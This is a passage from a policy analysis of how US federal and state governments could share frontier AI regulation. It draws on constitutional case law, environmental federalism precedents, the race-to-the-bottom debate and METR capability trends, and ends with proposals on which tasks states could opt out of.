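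Federal floors also raise a problem for licensing. If federal approval under the MONITOR Act were only a minimum, Illinois might forbid the release of a model that federal regulators had approved. A ban that affected only users in Illinois would be reasonable, but a state condition on training would again invite a challenge under the Commerce Clause.

None of these proposals is a conventional backstop, in which the federal rule applies only where a state fails to regulate. A conventional backstop would make little difference to the largest developers, because they offer their models in every state and only three states have frontier laws. Even if Congress exempted their business in those three states, the federal rule would still apply to them through their business in the other 47. A state rule could replace the federal one for these developers only if Congress assigned each developer to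 a home state.

The bills may lose Republican votes by keeping state laws. Obernolte, who wanted a uniform national standard, led the July bill but is not formally a sponsor of the revised one. Trahan has said she and Obernolte are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on January 3, 2027, will die. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which would probably help bills that preserve state laws, though President Trump could still veto them.

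### Congress's power over developers

Congress would base a frontier AI law mainly on its power over interstate commerce. It would not have to prove that the states could not deal with frontier AI alone, as Canada's Parliament might have to do for the provinces. Two Supreme Court cases show roughly where the limits on the commerce power lie.

*United States v. Lopez* (1995) concerned a high school student in San Antonio who brought a handgun to school. Federal prosecutors charged him under a 1990 law that banned guns near schools. The government argued that guns in schools lead to crime and poor education, which harm the national economy. The Supreme Court struck down the law by 5 to 4. Carrying a gun near a school is not an economic activity, and the majority thought the government's reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything. The law also did not require prosecutors to show any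 link between the gun and interstate commerce.

*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) concerned Californians who used homegrown marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed. They did not sell it, and it never left the state. The Court still held by 6 to 3 that Congress could ban it, because Congress could reasonably conclude that homegrown marijuana, taken together, would affect the national marijuana market and make federal drug law harder to enforce.

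Frontier AI is much closer to *Raich*. A developer that sells access to its model across the country is plainly engaged in interstate commerce, so Congress can set conditions on the sale. A model that a company trains and uses only in Texas is a harder case. Even then, the company produces something of great commercial value, usually with chips, data and workers from other states. Congress could reasonably conclude that unsafe internal models threaten the national market, for example by attacking companies elsewhere.

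As a precaution, the July bill also ties its definitions to interstate or foreign commerce, which the June draft's definitions did not do. It defines a foundation model as one that a company makes available or uses "in interstate or foreign commerce", and a frontier developer as a company operating in such commerce. This supplies the kind of link that was missing from the school gun law in *Lopez*. Congress added such a link to that law in 1996, and federal appeals courts have upheld the new version.

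Some AI laws could still exceed Congress's commerce power. If Congress banned individuals from asking a chatbot about certain chemicals, and defended the ban by citing the economic cost of crime, its argument would resemble the one that failed in *Lopez*. A law that regulates how companies build and sell frontier models doesn't depend on such a long chain of reasoning. The commerce power should therefore support every December bill, including the SAFE AI Act's limits on research inside a company, although those limits are the most likely to be challenged.

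### Blocking state laws and inviting states to help

Under *Murphy*, the wording of Section 9 of the July bill does not by itself make it unconstitutional, provided the law in substance regulates companies or gives them rights. The wording matters because the section bars states from adopting certain measures, which looks like the kind of order that the anti-commandeering rule forbids.

The July bill is legally strong where it replaces state reporting duties with federal ones for the same companies. It is more open to legal challenge where it blocks state rules for smaller models that no federal duty covers. The government could argue that Congress had given the developers of those models a right to be free of such duties, but the bill would be easier to defend in court if it either regulated them or left them to the states.

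The opt-in for attorneys general avoids the problem because no state has to join, and a state that stays out loses no money and keeps its other powers. The arrangement also has a precedent in the federal children's online privacy law, which has let state attorneys general sue companies since 1998 under similar rules on advance notice and overlapping federal cases.

The federal government's power to intervene and take priority weakens state enforcement, but it also makes that enforcement easier to defend under the Constitution. In *Printz*, the majority worried that Congress would weaken the president if it gave the job of carrying out federal law to state officials whom the president could not control. Developers would find that objection harder to make here, because the Justice Department can bring its own case and halt a state's.

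### Federal action without a statute

President Trump issued an order on voluntary reviews of AI models shortly before the June draft, Roll Call reported. By then, his administration's earlier attempt to override state AI laws by executive order had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Federal oversight had become more demanding by December. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would effectively write the administration's current approach to new models into law. They also report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Illinois won't require its audits until January 2028.

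A White House deadline can change what companies do within weeks, faster than any of the bills could. But it can't preempt a state law unless it rests on a power that Congress has granted, so developers will still have to meet Illinois's audit requirement. It also doesn't give state attorneys general the right to see the auditors' reports or to sue a company that hires a weak auditor. The next president could drop the requirement without Congress, and developers would then be bound only by the rules of the states that had kept their own.

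## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

The schemes in Canada, the United States, Australia, Germany and the European Union all combine a central rule with some local choice. They differ most in who decides whether a local rule is adequate and in what happens when it is not.

| Scheme | Benchmark | When the central rule applies | Who runs it | Stricter local rules | Legal basis | Outcome |
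|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian carbon pricing | Minimum price per tonne | When cabinet lists a province | Province, or federal government if listed | Allowed | National concern doctrine | Price in every province at first, then exceptions and cuts |
| US air quality plans | National air standards | When a state has no adequate plan | State, or EPA | Allowed | Interstate commerce | Federal plans years late |
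| US surface mining | National minimum standards | Always, with federal inspectors if a state program is missing or poor | State, or Interior Department | Allowed | Interstate commerce | Federal takeover in Tennessee |
| US vehicle emissions | At least as protective as federal standards overall | Unless EPA grants California a waiver | EPA, or California under a waiver | Only California's, or exact copies | Interstate commerce | More than 100 waivers, then reversals |
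| Australian project approvals | National environmental standards | Until the minister accredits a state | Federal minister, or accredited state | Allowed | Treaty and corporations powers | No working approval agreement by June 2026 |
| German nature conservation | None outside an exempt core | Until a Land passes its own law | Länder | Allowed outside the core | Right to deviate in the Basic Law | 241 departures by 2020, some stricter and some looser |
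| EU environmental law | EU minimum | Always | Member states | Allowed, with notice | Article 193 | Tighter German landfill limits survived in court |
| EU internal market law | Common EU rule | Always | Mostly member states | Rarely, with Commission approval | Article 114 | Upper Austria's crop ban failed |

In each case the central authority had the legal power to set a minimum, though it sometimes had to defend that power in court. The trouble usually came later, from the central authority itself, as when Canada's cabinet lowered its own carbon price and EPA acted late and then reversed itself. Open refusal by a state, as in Tennessee and Texas, was easier to deal with because a federal agency could take over the work.

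American vehicle law and the EU's internal market rules limit stricter local standards the most. Both cover goods that companies sell across borders, such as cars and seeds. The schemes that give local governments more freedom mostly cover places, such as mines, power stations and nature reserves. A frontier model belongs partly in each group, because companies sell it across borders but much of the danger depends on how its developer builds and secures it.

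Environmental backstops also relied on four conditions that frontier AI may not meet. Officials could compare local rules with the national one, the problem changed slowly, local governments had inspectors, and the source of the harm stayed in one place.

### Comparing safety rules without a common unit

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so officials can compare two provinces' prices in dollars. Even so, officials applying Canada's equivalence test approved systems whose credits sold for far less than the headline price. AI safety has no common unit like this, since protection depends on how quickly a developer reports a theft, how skilled its auditor is and whether its staff feel free to raise problems, and nobody knows how to convert one of these into another.

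Suppose Congress let a state's law replace the federal one if it matched New York's deadlines for incident reports and Illinois's rule on yearly audits. California's SB 53 would fail an item-by-item comparison.

| Item | Federal test | California's SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | Fail |
| Report when life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | Pass |
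| Independent audit | Every year | None | Fail |
| Whistleblower protection | Not required | Yes | No credit |

Officials judging the law as a whole could give California credit for protecting whistleblowers, since an employee who reports that a company is ignoring its safety framework may reveal what an auditor would have found. California's longer reporting deadline is harder to make up for. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also covers American state laws, explains that fast reports let state authorities respond promptly. California's 24-hour rule allows this in the most urgent cases, but the state could still learn of a stolen model twelve days after New York did.

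The overall result would depend on how much weight officials gave each part. Suppose they score reporting, audits and whistleblower protection from 0 to 1. A law that exactly met the federal test would score 1, 1 and 0, while California might score 0.5, 0 and 1. With equal weights, California needs 2 points and gets 1.5, so it fails. If whistleblower protection counts double, California still needs 2 points but gets 2.5, so it passes. Officials could not determine the right weights by measurement. California's vehicle standards also face a test "in the aggregate", but regulators can at least measure each pollutant in grams per mile.

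A test based on results could credit California with protection that comes from other states' laws. The largest developers must obey the New York and Illinois laws anyway, so Californians would get much of the protection the federal test was meant to secure, but New York and Illinois could repeal those laws.

Congress would do better to list a few duties that officials can check one at a time, and to give states no credit for extra provisions. States would lose some freedom, because a state that replaced a required audit with something better would still fail to meet the federal minimum. Congress could restore some of that freedom by letting the federal agency approve a substitute after a trial in which developers used both methods.

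Officials would find it much harder to judge whether a developer's precautions work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had close access to Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about it. Two state agencies with less access would probably disagree more often.

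### Federal deadlines and the pace of AI

The Clean Air Act gives EPA two years to issue a federal plan after a state fails to produce an adequate one. AI models can change a great deal in that time. METR tracks their progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

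If the length of tasks that AI models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, a model released at the end of EPA's two years could do tasks about 100 times as long as one released at the start. Shorter delays matter too, since even a four-month delay would be enough for task length to double.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | A possible limit for deciding on an AI waiver | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
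| 6 months | European Commission's usual limit for deciding on a stricter national rule | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 18 months | EPA's limit for reviewing a state plan | 5 | 32 times |
| 2 years | EPA's limit for issuing a federal plan | 6.7 | 100 times |

These figures are rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But growth compounds, so a 10% error in the doubling time would put the two-year increase anywhere between about 67 and 170 times. The trend can also change. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run rate at one doubling every six to seven months, which would produce only about a thirteenfold increase in two years.

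A time horizon doesn't measure risk. A model with a ten-hour horizon still fails half the ten-hour tasks in the test, and its horizon may be far shorter in other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight, and a leading 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Equal proportional increases in horizon also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

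The danger from a model also depends on whether it can do the specific tasks an attack requires, who can use it, whether its safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. A hundredfold increase in time horizon might add little danger if the developer guarded the model closely, but a great deal if the longer horizon let the model complete the one step that had stopped people from making a weapon.

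Even so, the calculation is a good reason not to copy EPA's timetable. Congress should have a complete federal rule in force before any state opts out, so the agency can step in as quickly as EPA did in Texas. The benchmark also needs regular review, because a state could pass a test written for this year's models and be badly prepared for next year's.

### Who can inspect a developer

Congress shared environmental regulation with the states partly because it needed their help. Dwyer, in *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption*, writes that it needed the states to fit policy to local conditions and, even more, to provide technical staff. Both reasons are weaker for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers and poses much the same danger everywhere.

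States became more capable environmental regulators with practice. In the 1990s, law professor Peter Swire argued that the case for central expertise had weakened because many states had built large, sophisticated environmental agencies. States will find this harder to repeat for frontier AI because most have no frontier developer to inspect.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a more useful comparison. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, it keeps two inspectors on site. An AI regulator that did the same at each of ten developers would need only twenty resident inspectors, but it would also need a much larger technical staff to support them by testing models.

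Inspectors also need a legal right to see a company's records and to share what they find. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this would keep confidential information from helping other developers. The concern is legitimate, but a state would need to see the unredacted report to rely on another state's inspection.

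Auditors will be scarce at first. ARI points out that there is not yet an independent private market for auditing frontier developers, and argues that the government must do the work until one develops. If Illinois, other states and the federal government all required separate audits in the next two years, they would compete for the same small group of specialists. One shared audit, with extra questions from any state that wanted them, would make better use of those specialists.

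States' local capacity therefore gives them a much weaker claim to run an AI scheme than it did in environmental law. California is the most plausible exception.

### Fixed plants and mobile models

Unlike a mining company, which cannot move its coal seam, an AI developer can rent computing power in a state with weaker rules for its next training run without moving its staff. A federal agency would have to decide which state a developer belonged to before deciding whether that state had opted out.

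Congress could assign each developer to the state where it has its headquarters. California would then regulate several of the country's leading developers, and its decision to opt out would affect people in states that had no say in it. If Congress assigned developers by place of training instead, they could choose their regulator by choosing a data center. The place of use is harder to manipulate, but a popular model has users in every state, so its developer would have fifty regulators for the same training run.

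Judging a state only by what happens inside its borders can encourage it to shift harm to other states. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes how the Clean Air Act's limits on local pollution encouraged states to accept taller chimneys, which carried the pollution to other states. In 1970 the United States had two chimneys taller than 500 feet. By 1985 it had more than 180, including 23 taller than 1,000 feet.

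In an AI version, a state would bar its own hospitals and agencies from using a risky model but let the developer train it there and sell it everywhere else. The state could show that it protected its residents well, while people in other states bore most of the danger. An equivalence test for frontier AI should therefore compare how well each law protects people outside the state, and reject any law that exempts models sold only outside it.

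### Whether states compete by weakening their rules

The usual argument for national minimum standards is that states would otherwise weaken their rules to attract companies, in a "race to the bottom". Revesz, a law professor at New York University, challenged this argument in 1992 and answered his critics in his 1997 article.

Revesz starts by presuming that states should set their own environmental rules, because people in different places want different amounts of protection and the costs and benefits of protection vary by place. He compares a state to a business that sells the right to operate within the state's borders. If competition between businesses is usually good for society, he sees no reason to assume that competition between states is bad.

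He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab in which states compete for investment by choosing a tax on capital and an environmental standard. More investment raises residents' wages, but a state has to give up some tax revenue or clean air to attract it. Each state tightens its standard until the value residents place on slightly cleaner air equals the wages they would lose. Under the model's assumptions, this is also the best result for society.

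Real states don't always meet those assumptions. Revesz accepts that a company with market power could get a state to set too lax a standard. But a state with market power could impose too strict a standard, so competition might justify a federal ceiling in some cases and a floor in others. He also argues that if Congress fixed environmental standards, states would compete by weakening other rules or by cutting taxes and public services.

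In frontier AI, developers and states can both have market power. A leading developer can threaten to build its next data center elsewhere, while California has a concentration of skilled workers that the developer would struggle to replace. It is therefore unclear from competition alone whether state rules would be too weak or too strict.

Harm that crosses state borders is a much clearer reason for federal regulation, and Revesz calls it "compelling" where states cannot easily bargain with one another. His work is a good argument against national rules on local uses of AI, but it supports a national minimum for catastrophic risk. He would limit that minimum to cross-border harm and leave other choices to the states.

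Critics think Revesz underestimates the race to the bottom. Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, surveyed state environmental regulators and concluded that many states had relaxed their standards to attract or keep industry. Because those standards had little effect on where companies located, the states probably gained too little to make up for the lost protection. Daniel Esty argued that states act strategically and that cross-border pollution and political failures make the problem worse. Revesz replied that Esty was combining several problems that each called for a different federal response.

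More recent evidence favors the critics. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined how states enforced federal mining and air pollution rules over 35 years. As the theory predicts, states responded more to lax enforcement by their competitors than to strict enforcement. In mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents. But a substantial number of states have set air standards stricter than the federal ones, so competition does not always weaken rules.

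The enforcement finding matters for an AI backstop because mining and air pollution already had federal minimum rules. A state can keep a law that meets the benchmark and still compete for companies by inspecting them less. The equivalence test should therefore cover a state's number of inspections, staffing and actual penalties, as well as the text of its law.

Engel's remedy was to have groups of states set standards together, as northeastern states had done on ozone. California, New York and Illinois could form a similar body to share inspectors and accept one another's audits, but it would not bind states that stayed out.

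### Floors that become ceilings

Buzbee favors floors, but supporters of ceilings argue that a single rule gives manufacturers certainty and lets them plan. This helps a company choosing a reporting system, but only slightly when the differences are a few days and a different form.

Buzbee's argument also depends on states using the room a floor leaves them, but many have instead passed "no more stringent" laws, which stop their own environmental agencies from going beyond federal requirements. The title of *The Floor is Now the Ceiling* (2026) describes the result. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. If Congress sets a low floor for AI and expects states to raise it, probably only a few will.

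Recent writing on AI and federalism mostly distinguishes how developers build models from how people use them. Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee that a model trained under one state's rules differs from a model trained under another's.

Revesz thought uniform rules could make sense for products, because different product standards would break up a national market, but made less sense for rules about how companies make things. A training rule governs how a company makes a model, but it can also change the product that everyone receives. Revesz's reasoning therefore supports uniform training rules, at least where state requirements would conflict.

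Frazier goes further and would give the national government exclusive authority over frontier models, even when Congress has not acted. His argument does not justify this, because state rules on reports and audits do not change the model. Congress can also override a state rule that goes too far. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food in 2016, and within a month President Obama signed a law replacing such state rules with a much weaker federal one.

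In a 2025 article in the magazine Compact, Wesley Hodges and Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation proposed a different kind of opt-in. Under their plan, the federal government and the states would offer voluntary "AI charters", and a company that met a charter's conditions would get some protection from lawsuits. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose stricter rules on the issues the charter covered. Hodges and Cochrane compare this to company law, where a business incorporated in Delaware follows Delaware's rules on its internal affairs wherever it operates.

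The comparison with Delaware is weak for catastrophic risk. Delaware's rules mostly govern relations between a company's shareholders and directors, who chose to be involved with it, whereas people hurt by an AI accident did not. Hodges and Cochrane would add minimum federal protections to prevent a race to the bottom, and for frontier safety those minimums would have to provide almost all the protection.

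A federal government can also narrow state choices without setting an explicit ceiling. Lawfare uses the term "managed federalism" for arrangements that preserve state authority on paper but put conditions on it in practice. An opt-out could become such an arrangement if a federal agency kept asking for changes before it approved a state's program. Requiring the agency to decide by a fixed deadline and explain its decision in writing would give states some protection.

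### Tasks that states could take over

The tasks in a frontier AI law differ in how far their effects spread and how quickly someone must act, so Congress does not need to give states the same choice over all of them.

| Task | Should states be able to opt out? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on local uses | Yes | The state does not weaken duties on developers |
| Incident reports | Yes | Every report also reaches the federal regulator immediately |
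| Audits | Yes | A common minimum standard, with full reports for other regulators |
| Liability | Yes | Victims in other states keep their right to sue |
| Halting a dangerous model | No | States may add limits on use within their borders |

An opt-out works best for rules on local uses of AI. If one state wants doctors to check every medical recommendation from an AI system and another does not, the people affected can see the difference and vote on it. Revesz's reasons for favoring local choice apply here because preferences, costs and benefits all vary from state to state.

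Incident reporting rules are easy to compare because officials can check each rule's deadline and list of reportable events. A state could run its own reporting system if its deadline were no later than the federal one and its definition of an incident were at least as broad. It should pass on each report at once, because a theft discovered in California may threaten a bank in Ohio. States that do not want to run a system could still help enforce the federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a precedent in food labeling, where Congress set strict national rules that states could enforce but not change.

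Audits need more supervision. A state could choose the auditor and manage the work, but the federal regulator should set the minimum questions and be able to repeat a poor audit. Otherwise, a state could attract a developer by hiring auditors who rarely found problems. Testing for dangerous capabilities is better done once, nationally, with the results available to every state. Revesz thought the savings from central regulation were most plausible in this kind of risk assessment, because each state has little reason to repeat it.

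Liability rules also suit local choice, since courts already apply different state laws to injuries. Buzbee values lawsuits partly because they bring out information differently from regulation. A court can order a developer to hand over documents that it never gave a regulator. But a state should not be able to use an opt-out to protect a local developer from claims by people elsewhere. Congress could give those people a federal right to sue that no state could remove.

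### Why halting a model should stay national

An order to halt a dangerous model has to work everywhere at once. If Texas could opt out, a data center there could keep running a model that the rest of the country had shut down. An equivalence test would not solve the problem, because officials would have to compare two governments' emergency decisions while the emergency continued.

The national government already makes some of these decisions. ARI recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI wants Congress to replace this informal control with clear rules on when the government may prohibit, restrict or pause a model. Such rules would let a developer challenge a bad order in court.

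The main danger in giving this task to one regulator is that it may fail to act. A state could not then protect itself by limiting use of the model within its borders, because that would not stop an attack from elsewhere. Congress could let any state attorney general submit evidence of an imminent danger and require the regulator to answer within, say, 48 hours. If the regulator missed the deadline or gave no adequate reason for refusing, the attorney general could ask a federal court for a nationwide emergency order.
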